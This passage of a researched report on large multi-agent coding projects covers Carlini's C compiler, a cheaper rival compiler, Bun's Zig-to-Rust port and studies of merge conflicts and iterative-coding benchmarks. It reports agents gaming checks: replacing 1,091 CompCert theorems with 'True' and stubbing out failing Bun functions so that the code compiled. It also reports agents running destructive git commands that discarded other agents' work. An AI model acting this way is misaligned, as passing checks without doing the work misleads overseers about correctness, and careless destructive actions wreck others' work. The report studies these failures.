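The model clearly mattered too. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 then produced one that could. Finding out how much the codebase itself held the agents back would require running a newer model twice with the same tests and budget, once starting from the existing compiler and once from an empty repository. If it got further from the empty repository, the old code would be the obstacle.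 In controlled experiments where agents keep extending their own code, quality declines with each round, so the existing code may have held these agents back, but Carlini's project can't show whether it did.

### A second compiler and a stricter check

A team at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University had agents build another C compiler from scratch, with a later and much cheaper model. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, in which parent agents divide the work and review each change before it enters the shared version.

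| | Carlini's compiler | Huang and colleagues' compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Coordination | lock files | parent agents |
| Sessions | nearly 2,000 | 1,019 |
| Time | two weeks | 123.4 hours |
| Model cost | just under $20,000 | $44.38 |
| Rust code | 100,000 lines | 219,676 lines |
| Real programs in the tests | Linux, PostgreSQL, FFmpeg and others | SQLite and LZ4 |

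The second compiler cost about 1/450 as much, but its tests did not include the Linux kernel, where Carlini's agents got stuck. It has more than twice as much code. Parent review caught at least one obvious case of sprawl, when an agent accidentally committed 74,107 lines of generated output and its parent removed them three seconds later.

This compiler at first passed 61 of a fixed set of 100 Csmith programs. After repairs it passed 93, and the other seven also timed out under Clang. A later revision still passed the same 93. Huang and colleagues therefore showed that the repairs survived further work, which Carlini had struggled to achieve. But the agents had used those same 100 programs to make the repairs, whereas Regehr kept generating new ones.

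Carlini warned that unless the check is nearly perfect, Claude will solve the wrong problem. That can happen even when the check is a mathematical proof. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert used parallel agents to move CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from one proof system to another. The agents first translated the definitions and theorems and left most proofs for later. The code built successfully, but agents had replaced theorems with "True" in 1,091 places. "True" is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing about the compiler. Other agents found these replacements by comparing the translation with the original before the main proof work began.

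## Bun's move to Rust: a million lines merged on the strength of tests

Unlike Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler, which were experiments that no customer depended on, Bun already had users when agents rewrote it in May 2026. Bun is a JavaScript runtime, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and it also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewriting. Sumner (2026) discloses his employment and the model's role in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, and most of what outsiders know about the project comes from him.

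Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which the programmer must free memory the program no longer needs. Bun sometimes crashed because it used memory it had already freed, or freed the same memory twice. Rust's compiler rejects most code with these faults, except in passages marked `unsafe`. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to port Bun by hand, with no time for bug fixes or new features.

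The agents took 11 days to rewrite 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in Rust. They made 6,502 commits, not counting merges. Sumner ran them in about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code. At Anthropic's public prices, the model would have cost around $165,000, or 16 cents for each of the million lines added, compared with 20 cents a line for Carlini's compiler. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, points out that Anthropic paid less because it sells tokens at a margin.

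### A guide, a table and three files

Sumner wanted Rust code that read like a direct translation, with the same architecture and features. Improvements could wait until after the release. He chose to port everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages that must later be removed.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a porting guide, which Gergely describes as a 600-line file. One rule banned Rust's standard file and network functions, since Bun has its own. Another let agents rearrange code to satisfy the borrow checker, the part of Rust's compiler that tracks which code may use a piece of memory. They were not to use raw pointers, which the borrow checker doesn't track, just to avoid its errors. Without such a guide, each agent would have had to settle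 these questions alone, probably with different answers from file to file.

The second document was a table of lifetimes. In Rust, a lifetime is the period during which a reference to memory remains valid, and Zig code doesn't state it. A Zig object may point to a network connection without any record of whether it owns the connection or only borrows it. Two agents working on different files could both write code that frees the connection, or each leave that to the other. Sumner had agents trace every field of every data structure and propose a lifetime for it. Two reviewers checked each difficult case before it went into the table. Another round of review checked for contradictions between the table and the guide, and Sumner read the result himself.

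He then tried the procedure on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others compared it with the original and the two documents, and a fourth applied their corrections.

### Two minutes into the full run

The full run went wrong after about two minutes. The agents were sharing a folder. One ran `git stash`, another ran `git stash pop`, and then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`.

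These commands are routine for a programmer working alone in a folder. `git stash` saves all uncommitted edits to tracked files and returns those files to the last commit. `git stash pop` restores the most recently saved set of edits. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits. Git has no record of which agent made which edit, so each command affects every agent's work. If one agent runs `git stash` while another is halfway through a file, the second agent finds the old version and may start again. An agent that runs `git stash pop` may restore another agent's edits. Edits discarded by a hard reset are usually gone for good, because Git's history contains only committed work. Sumner doesn't report how much work the agents lost.

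Bun's repository is so large that giving each agent its own worktree would have filled the disk. Worktrees of one repository also share a single stash list, so an agent could still have picked up another's edits. Sumner instead changed the agents' instructions to forbid `git stash`, `git reset` and any other Git command that didn't commit a specific file at once. He also banned cargo, Rust's build tool, and all other slow commands.

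The new rule suited the port because each Zig file became one Rust file, so an agent that committed only its own file did not disturb the other agents' work. Sumner then split the run across four worktrees with 16 agents in each, mainly for speed. He mentions no further collisions, although the rule was only an instruction in a prompt.

He did want stronger protection later, when agents began to run Bun's tests, some of which write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. He used Linux's own controls to limit those tests' memory and processor use, because they needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

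### Two reviewers for each change

To fix compiler errors, the 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. According to Sumner, a reviewer saw only the diff, the list of added and removed lines, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. This was meant to keep the author's reasoning from the reviewer, who might otherwise accept a mistaken assumption along with the code. Reviewers must have seen more than the diff at some stage, since those in the three-file trial also needed the Zig originals.

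One bug they caught was in the code that closes a pipe, the channel through which Bun reads another program's output. The Rust code used libuv, a C library, to close the pipe. libuv doesn't finish immediately, so it keeps the pipe's address and later calls a function that frees the memory. But the code held the pipe in a `Box`, which Rust frees automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of scope. Here that happened right after the close began. libuv would have kept the address of freed memory, and the function would have freed that memory a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. The fix used `Box::leak`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory and leaves that to the function libuv calls.

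Zig does not free memory automatically, so a faithful translation of correct Zig code can introduce this fault. The move to Rust was meant to prevent faults like this, but Rust's compiler did not catch it because the second half of the problem was in a C library.

Sumner doesn't say what share of the bugs the reviewers found. Anthropic estimated that its own automated review catches a third of bugs. If each of two reviewers did the same and they erred independently, both would miss 44% of the bugs (2/3 × 2/3). Two copies of the same model probably tend to miss the same kinds of bugs, which would make the true figure higher. But bugs in a mechanical port may be easier to spot than the ones behind Anthropic's estimate, which would lower it.

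### From 16,000 errors to a merge

At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet. Sumner wanted to split it into about 100 crates so that it would compile faster, but many of the pieces had circular dependencies. After agents resolved these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The broken code stayed on a separate branch while main still held the working Zig version, whereas Cursor's agents had left similarly broken code on the branch everyone used.

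Agents fixed the errors crate by crate. They had been told to get everything to compile, and they began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but do nothing. The agents translating CompCert had done much the same when they replaced theorems with "True". Bun's agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing both within a few hours.

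In the first two days of running Bun's tests in CI, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Some later builds passed on all six platforms, but the four test runs before the last one had failures on every platform. A single unreliable test can cause such a failure, so these results don't mean large parts of Bun were broken. The last run passed on every platform. Sumner checked that the tests had actually run, tried some commands by hand and merged the port on 14 May.

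Sumner was still treating the rewrite as an experiment days before the merge, when he wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out" (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*).

### The case for merging unread code

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in eleven days, a person would have had to read more than one line a second without sleep. Sumner read "a lot" of the code next to the Zig original and checked whether the review agents were catching differences between the two. Most of the port was therefore reviewed only by agents, if at all. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commit history, found 88 commits with the time zone of Sumner's computer and 6,667 from machines set to universal time. It treats the 88 as human decisions, but a time zone shows only which machine made a commit.

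Sumner justified the merge mainly by the test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, so they could check both the original and the Rust version. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Most of them predated the port, so the agents had not written them to suit their own code. Carlini, by contrast, had to build up his checks while his agents worked.

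Maintainers can't learn how the code works from the tests alone. For that, Sumner relied on the port's match with the old code, arguing that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. This is an advantage over Carlini's compiler, which had no human authors who could explain it. But the port also keeps whatever was wrong with the old design. It is longer, too. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counted 982,554 lines of Rust and 710,139 of Zig in the repository, an increase of 38%, some of which may come from differences between the languages.

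When agents made a mistake, Sumner changed the instructions that produced it and reran the agents. One correction could improve hundreds of files, as with the stubs. This method works for mistakes that recur often enough for somebody to notice a pattern, but only a reviewer or a test can find a mistake that occurs in a single file.

By July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Sumner describes four in detail.

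| Part of Bun | Zig version | First Rust version | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development server | a check, and the function call inside it, run in every build | release builds leave out both | live page updates break in some React projects |
| Reading UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes | ignores the last byte | stops the program | a crash |
| Store of long file names | room for 8.4 million | room for 270,272 | crashes in large projects |
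| Coloured terminal text | handles colour markers before inserting names | handles them afterwards | `oxfmt` appears as `oxfmtr` |

Most of the 19 came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. A reader who compares the two versions line by line may therefore see nothing wrong, which weakens the argument based on how closely they match. In the development server, for example, both versions put a call inside an assertion, a check that stops the program if a condition is false. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, so the call disappeared from the builds that users run.

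The third regression had a different cause. An agent had used 64 as a placeholder where the Zig code calculated 2,048, and had noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The reviewers missed the placeholder, and the tests didn't expose it because none of them used enough files.

### Kelley's objections

The best-known critic of the merge was Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. He is not neutral, since Bun had donated $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, and relations between the two projects had soured well before the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed the bugs in Bun's Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop" in Rust.

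Sumner's own account supports part of this. The team had run the tests on every commit with a tool that detects memory errors, and memory bugs still reached users. The port required less of the tests, because they only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, and Sumner counted on Rust's compiler to prevent many of the memory bugs. But the port could also introduce bugs that no test covered, as it did with the 19 regressions. Kelley is right that passing the suite could not rule these out. "Unreviewed" is too strong, given the two agent reviewers and Sumner's own reading, but neither amounts to a person reading every change.

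Kelley also disputes some of the benefits. Sumner credits the 2% to 5% gain in speed to cross-language link-time optimisation, which Kelley says Zig had supported throughout Bun's existence. Kelley argues that the work to shrink the program file had nothing to do with the language. Sumner partly concedes this, since he attributes the first reduction to fixing overuse of one Zig feature and later ones to general techniques. On macOS, the released Rust version was about 1 MB larger than the last Zig version. Sumner writes that the team fuzzed Bun (tested it with large numbers of generated inputs) around the clock, while Kelley recalls the team saying in calls that it fuzzed nothing. Kelley also asks how long the Rust version takes to compile, which Sumner does not report in his post.

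AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) responds to Kelley by defending the port as serious engineering, citing its guide, trial, reviewers and tests on several platforms. This answers the charge of carelessness but not the question about gaps in the test suite.

Another objection is that the port was easy because the agents had a working version to compare with. The programmer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this undersells the result. He argues that agents can produce very complex software whenever people build a good way to verify it. Bun's agents, however, inherited their way of verifying the port. Gergely's conditions for repeating it include an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens.

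Gergely considers Bun a well-engineered project, while Kelley saw "hacks on top of hacks" in its code. If Kelley is right, the Rust version has the same hacks. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a Zig forum thread about Kelley's post, one participant similarly argued that Anthropic had paid to get deeper into technical debt, the future work that a shortcut leaves behind. A conventional rewrite would have produced code in the usual Rust style, but Bun's code still has to be converted to that style. Sumner doesn't dispute that work remains, and he plans to do it gradually after the release.

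### After the merge

The merged port was not yet a stable release, but many people were using it within weeks through Claude Code, which switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) found the version number 1.4.0 in the program file on his own computer, while the newest public release of Bun was still 1.3.14. According to Sumner, barely anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work, but Claude Code doesn't use all of Bun.

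Prisma, a database company, ran the preview Rust version in production because the stable version had failed on its hosting service, which pauses idle programs and wakes them when a request arrives. After a pause, the stable version still counted dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. The Rust version recovered in Prisma's tests.

Version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The release notes list more than 2,900 fixed issues (Bun, 2026), but they count from version 1.3.0, so the figure includes fixes from before the port. To catch faults that nobody had foreseen, the team had also run a Claude session that continuously compared the preview version's output with that of 1.3.14 and of Node.js, the runtime that Bun imitates. This covers part of the gap that Kelley pointed out, though only after the merge. Version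 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with another 202 fixes (Bun, 2026).

Neither set of notes separates faults in the port from older ones, so the July count of 19 may be too low. For example, the notes for 1.4 mention a colour marker that appeared as plain text in error messages. This resembles the `oxfmtr` bug, but the notes give no cause for it.

In July, `unsafe` blocks contained about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5%. Most of the blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library. Sumner expects the share to fall but not to reach zero, because Bun will keep using C and C++ libraries. The compiler's guarantees depend on these lines being correct, and some were not. According to *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of changes from the week of the merge, the team began using Miri, a tool that detects memory errors the compiler can't see, and fixed a serious memory error in a data structure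 called HiveArray. By July, Miri covered a growing part of the code, but not all.

Sumner and the Bun team at Anthropic still maintain the project. The announcement of Bun 1.4 has five authors, and Sumner writes that the new code feels very similar to the old. Agents do some of the maintenance. When the fuzzer finds a fault in one of Bun's parsers, it is sent to Claude, which opens a pull request with a fix. People review these pull requests, and by July there had been only about 15 of them.

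On the day of the merge, the team could easily have gone back to Zig by reverting the merge with one commit. The last Zig release was two days old, and the Zig files were still in the repository as a reference, although the build no longer used them. A second pull request then proposed removing more than 600,000 lines of Zig, according to a summary on daily.dev. Even if the team merged it, the files would remain in Git's history.

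But every fix and feature since May exists only in Rust. Users can still install version 1.3.14, but it has the memory bugs that made Sumner leave Zig and lacks all later improvements. To return to Zig, the team would have to give up months of work or port it. Sumner writes that the choice of language was "until very recently" a one-way decision for a project like Bun, which suggests that agents could port the code back, but nobody has tried.

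## Conflicts between agents' pull requests on GitHub

Cursor's browser, Carlini's compiler and Bun were each run by a single team, which could change the rules when its agents' changes conflicted. Public pull requests cover a much wider range of projects, and researchers can replay the merges to see which ones conflict. Three studies from 2026 did this, all using AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Their main conflict rates range from 20% to 42%, partly because the studies merged different things.

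### One pull request and its base branch

A pull request proposes merging changes into a base branch, usually main. In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested whether agents' pull requests conflicted with their base branches. From 932,791 pull requests, they selected the 142,652 that had not been merged, had Git attempt each merge, and recorded whether it stopped at a textual conflict. For closed pull requests, they used the base branch as it stood at closing, and for open ones, its current version. They could replay 107,026 merges, of which 29,609 (27.67%) conflicted.

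An agent's pull request can conflict with anyone's work, including a change that a person made to main months later. The rate therefore reflects how far pull requests had fallen behind main as well as how often agents' changes collided. Excluding merged pull requests probably also raises the rate. If no merged pull request had ever conflicted, the rate for the whole collection would be about 4%. The true figure is higher because developers resolve some conflicts before merging, and Git doesn't preserve those conflicts afterwards.

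Copilot had the lowest conflict rate at 15%, followed by Cursor at 20%, Devin at 23%, Claude Code at 26% and Codex at 32%. Codex wrote 69% of the sample, and without it the overall rate would be 18%. But the agents' unmerged pull requests are not directly comparable, because the agents differ in how much of their work gets merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted closed pull requests in 489 popular Python projects, where maintainers had merged 90% of Codex's and 38% of Devin's. If other projects are similar, unmerged pull requests are a small share of Codex's work but most of Devin's.

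Larger changes conflicted more often, up to a point. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the pull requests into ten groups by the number of lines added and deleted. In the group with a median of 2 lines, 9.9% conflicted. The conflict rate was nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines and levelled off at 32% to 33% for medians from 46 to 185 lines.

None of the three studies has a comparable sample of human pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier work on 2,731 Java projects, in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. Those were merges that people completed, so the two rates can't show whether agents' pull requests conflict more often than people's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared merged pull requests from agents and humans, 2,275 from each, but they looked at defects, not conflicts. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most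 of the differences were not statistically significant.

### Two open pull requests

Two pull requests can each merge cleanly into main and still conflict with each other. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked for such pairs among 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 projects, from December 2024 to July 2025. About 79% of the pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same project. The agents weren't necessarily working at the same time, since a finished pull request can wait weeks for a decision. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, for example two Codex sessions.

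The researchers sampled one pair of pull requests per project, or two if the project also had a pair from different products. They then used Git to merge the two branches in each pair, starting from the latest version the branches had in common. Of 601 pairs from the same product, 119 conflicted (19.8%), compared with 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%).

Most of the conflicting files (84%) contained source code. In 58% of the conflicts, both branches had changed the same part of a file. In another 27%, one branch had edited a file that the other deleted, and in 15%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. When one branch has edited a file and the other has deleted it, someone first has to decide whether the file should exist, so choosing between lines isn't enough to resolve the conflict.

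Three months later, the same researchers qualified these results in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026). In the 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, the conflict rates were 28% for pairs from the same product and 43% for pairs from different products, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The researchers no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

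They also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts (47%), the two pull requests had edited no files in common. For example, suppose an agent starts a branch on Monday and edits the checkout page. On Tuesday, a developer changes the same lines in main. On Wednesday, a second agent starts a branch from main and edits only the search page. When Git merges the two agents' branches, it compares both with Monday's version. The second branch includes Tuesday's change to the checkout page, so it conflicts with the first, even though the second agent never edited that page.

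To test this explanation, Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild the 79 pairs with only each agent's own edits. They succeeded with 48, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Only 88 of the 715 pairs with complete data (about 12%) conflicted and had a file that both agents had edited. Many of the other conflicts may be between one outdated pull request and main, as in the AgenticFlict data.

The October paper also includes a larger test with pairs that maintainers had merged and that changed at least one source file in common.

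| What Git merged | Sample | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| An unmerged pull request and its base branch | 107,026 pull requests | 27.7% |
| Two open pull requests from the same product | 601 pairs | 19.8% |
| Two open pull requests from different products | 115 pairs | 41.7% |
| Two pull requests that share a source file and that maintainers later merged | 5,936 pairs | 21.1% |

The rate in the last row is barely higher than 19.8%, even though sharing a source file should make a conflict more likely. This is probably because the sample leaves out pull requests that maintainers rejected or abandoned. The rate also rose with size, from 10% for pairs with up to 1,000 modified lines to 34% for pairs with more than 20,000. In the AgenticFlict data, even changes of about 25 lines conflicted nearly 30% of the time, perhaps because a small change still goes out of date if nobody merges it.

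Subramanian and colleagues examined the code after both merges for 162 of these conflicts. The resulting code exactly matched the later pull request in half of the conflicting passages they could locate. Keeping the earlier version, the later version or both would have reproduced 76% of the passages. An exact match with the later pull request doesn't show that the result was correct, because the later version may have included the earlier change or overwritten it.

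### How the number of pairs grows

A set of *n* open pull requests contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. If 1% of pairs conflict, ten pull requests produce 0.45 conflicts on average and fifty produce 12.25, about 27 times as many. The average pull request also becomes harder to merge, because its expected number of conflicts rises from 0.09 to 0.49.

Real conflicts are much less evenly spread. Ten projects account for 91.4% of the overlapping pairs that Xu and colleagues counted. Because they sampled so few pairs per project, their 19.8% describes a typical project better than a typical pair. Conflicts also concentrate in certain files. In the October data, only 7.4% of 577,045 pairs edited the same file, and 65% of those had exactly one file in common. Project-wide files such as `README.md` and `package.json` were among those most often shared.

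Twelve conflicts among fifty changes may come from one change that renames a widely used function and clashes with twelve others. A team can merge that change first and have the other agents update their branches, whereas twelve unrelated conflicts would need twelve separate decisions. Dividing the work also reduces the number of pairs that can conflict, provided the parts are independent. If the fifty changes are split into five groups of ten, each in its own part of the code, that number falls from 1,225 to 225.

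It is hard to tell in advance which tasks will overlap. Subramanian and colleagues gave a language model the titles and descriptions of two pull requests and asked whether both would edit the same file. The model rated a pair that did overlap above a pair that didn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a simulation based on 97 projects, delaying the changes that another model predicted would overlap prevented a median of 92% of the overlaps, but the work took 65% longer. Doing everything one after another took 167% longer.

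A trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so testing all 1,225 pairs of branches would take about 25 seconds at that speed. Subramanian and colleagues therefore recommend testing every pair once the branches exist, instead of predicting textual conflicts. But a clean trial merge doesn't show whether the combined program works.

### Clean merges that fail

There is no good estimate of how often agents' changes cause semantic conflicts like the one over the shop's invoices. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, looked for such cases in Django, a widely used web framework. They took 417 pairs of related pull requests that had merged without textual conflict, and had agents redo both tasks in each pair without seeing each other's work. They counted a failure only if a test passed with each change alone and failed with both, which happened in one of 834 runs.

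Their first count had been much too high because they had tested each change alone with only its own tests, but tested the merged changes with both sets. If one agent's change broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict. Almost all the apparent conflicts disappeared when they ran the same tests every time.

The researchers then created tasks in which a conflict was likely. A script changed one of 12 existing Django functions, for example by renaming it, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a short, accurate message about the finished change, it avoided the failure in 89 of 108 runs.

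Neither rate applies to everyday work. The 97% comes from tasks designed to conflict, and the one case in 834 comes from tasks that developers had already made compatible during development and review. The message also described a finished change, while an agent working in parallel often has only a plan or half-finished code to report.

### Two agents with related features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can coordinate such work themselves. It contains 652 tasks for 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents different features that are compatible but affect overlapping code. The researchers had built working versions of all the features together, so every task has a solution. Each agent works on its own copy and can send messages to the other, but can't see the other's code. The researchers then merge the two changes, using a small model to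 resolve trivial differences such as indentation. The result must pass the hidden tests for both features.

When agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided two features between them, they succeeded in only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both. Letting the agents message each other significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't significantly improve the success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29% of the runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of the other runs. In one failed task, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

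In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. If features succeeded independently, at the rate implied by the two-agent result, all three would succeed 57% of the time and all four 47%. The measured rates are lower, so the extra agents probably also interfered with each other's work.

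These results came from older models. In May, CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and also let the agents exchange code through Git.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents with shared Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| A lead agent and a second agent, with a shared task list and notes | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

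Two equal agents were now only five percentage points behind a single agent, but the model and the arrangement had both changed, so it isn't clear which narrowed the gap. The team with a lead did best because the lead combined both features and tested the result. This extra work also made the team slower than a single agent, even though the single agent was timed on a busier machine. The tasks were small in all three arrangements, and larger ones might gain more from being divided.

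For tightly connected features, agents still did better working in sequence than in parallel. According to CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), the best sequential method, in which one agent handed the next an explicit agreement about the code, solved 8 of 14 such tasks. One agent alone solved 5, and the two parallel methods solved 3 and 2. Fourteen tasks are too few to measure the differences precisely.

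### Three versions of one feature

Agents can also duplicate each other's work without breaking anything. The developer Helge Sverre often ran five to eight agents on Glue, his terminal coding agent. One added a way to list the available AI models. Another, working on a different problem, built its own version under a different class name. A third needed the list for its feature, saw neither version and wrote another.

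Sverre points out in *Agentic Drift* that duplicate files can merge cleanly, compile and pass the tests. But if three files each list a supplier's models and the supplier later changes how it names them, someone has to find and update all three lists, and any they miss will show old names. Combining the duplicates early is easier because fewer features depend on each one.

At one point Sverre had four open pull requests, two of them with merge conflicts, and more than ten other branches with work on them. One pull request removed a cache that another relied on. Deciding what to merge and in what order took him longer than building any single feature. He estimates that two agents create about 1.5 times as much integration work and eight agents about five times as much, but these are impressions from one project.

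Maintainers also see duplicates in public projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) manually examined 600 rejected agent pull requests and found 142 in which a maintainer pointed to another pull request that already made the same change. Earlier work cited by Ogenrwot and Businge attributes only a little over 1% of rejections to merge conflicts. The samples differ, but they suggest that maintainers reject far more agent pull requests as duplicates than because of conflicts. Comparing file names would miss many duplicates. Subramanian and colleagues found that 80% of 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles had no edited file in common, although similar titles don't prove that two changes do the same thing.

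Many duplicates never reach a pull request. Sarkar (2026) notes in *Before the Pull Request* that when two agents race to finish a task, the winner may be the only one to leave a trace. Using a coordination tool he had built, he simulated 32 agents choosing from a shared pool of tasks. The agents were simple programs, not AI models. Without coordination, 78% of the completed work repeated something already done. Locks reduced this only to 64%, because an agent could still pick up a task after another had finished it and released the lock. When the agents could also see which tasks were finished, the duplication stopped. The percentages depend on his simulation, but real locks also let agents repeat a finished task once the lock is released.

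### What public pull requests say about private code

Git merges private code the same way, so the number of pull request pairs that could conflict grows just as it does in public projects, and branches still become outdated, but the conflict rates may differ. A company can assign each task to one agent and merge changes within hours, which should reduce both conflicts and duplicates. But it can also run far more agents at once than most public projects do. Xu and colleagues warn that stricter branch rules could produce different patterns, and their data ends in July 2025, before most current models existed.

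Pull requests also show little of what happens inside a large multi-agent run. Cursor's agents committed straight to a shared branch, and Bun's port reached main as a single merge. A sample like AIDev would miss the collisions in both projects, as well as Sverre's ten or more branches without pull requests.

Researchers can't recognise every agent's pull request. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the usual clues that an agent was involved, such as a branch name that begins with `codex/`, a label or a special account. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Claude Code by a line in the description that credits Claude as co-author. If a developer removes that line, the pull request looks like a person's work. This may be one reason Claude Code accounts for only 779 of the 107,026 pull requests in the AgenticFlict analysis.

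A company has better records of its own agents' work. It can try merging every pair of branches, including branches nobody proposed for merging, and run both sets of tests on the result. Xia and colleagues say that measuring how often clean merges fail would require such records, from before anyone has reviewed or repaired the code.

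## What happens to code that agents keep extending

Agents working at the same time can create conflicts, but a codebase can also get worse when agents work one after another, because each builds on what the previous one left. This may have happened in Carlini's compiler, where new features kept breaking old ones. Researchers have since tested how well agents extend their own code, but in each experiment only one agent changes the code at a time, so the results don't cover parallel agents.

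### Thirty-six problems in stages

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The agent has to work with its own early decisions, because nobody replaces a poor solution with a good one between checkpoints.

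In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to find text in Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. Later checkpoints add searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program has to rewrite much of it to support the other languages. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. It sees a few examples but never the tests.

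A checkpoint counts as solved only if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. None of the 15 models solved every checkpoint of even one problem. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). One fault can lower this score repeatedly, because a fault from the second checkpoint makes every later one fail until the agent repairs it. Without the old tests, GPT-5.5 solved 28.1%. With only the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, it solved 66.8% and Opus 4.6 solved 67.3%. The best agents therefore usually built the main features but got other cases wrong.

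Across all models, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. But later checkpoints may be harder, and no agent started one from good code, so the benchmark can't show how much of the drop came from the agents' own earlier work.

GPT-5.5 was the newest model in that test, but newer ones also struggle with long series of requests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. One task starts with an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and continues version by version to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each step. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, completing every step of a task in 18.5% of its attempts. On 38 of the tasks, no model succeeded in any of its four attempts.

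An agent fails a task if it fails any one step, so these figures are a poor measure of how often agents fail a single step. The tasks average 8.3 steps. If all steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that passed 82% of steps would complete about 18.5% of the tasks. An agent may also fail a step because the request was hard, rather than because the inherited code was poor.

### Measuring verbosity and erosion

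Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code at every checkpoint, whether or not it passed the tests. Their first measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. They wrote 137 rules to find wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once, and found duplicates by looking for passages with the same structure. A line with both problems counts once. For example, if 200 lines of a 1,000-line program break a rule and 150 are duplicated, with 50 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 300/1,000, or 0.30.

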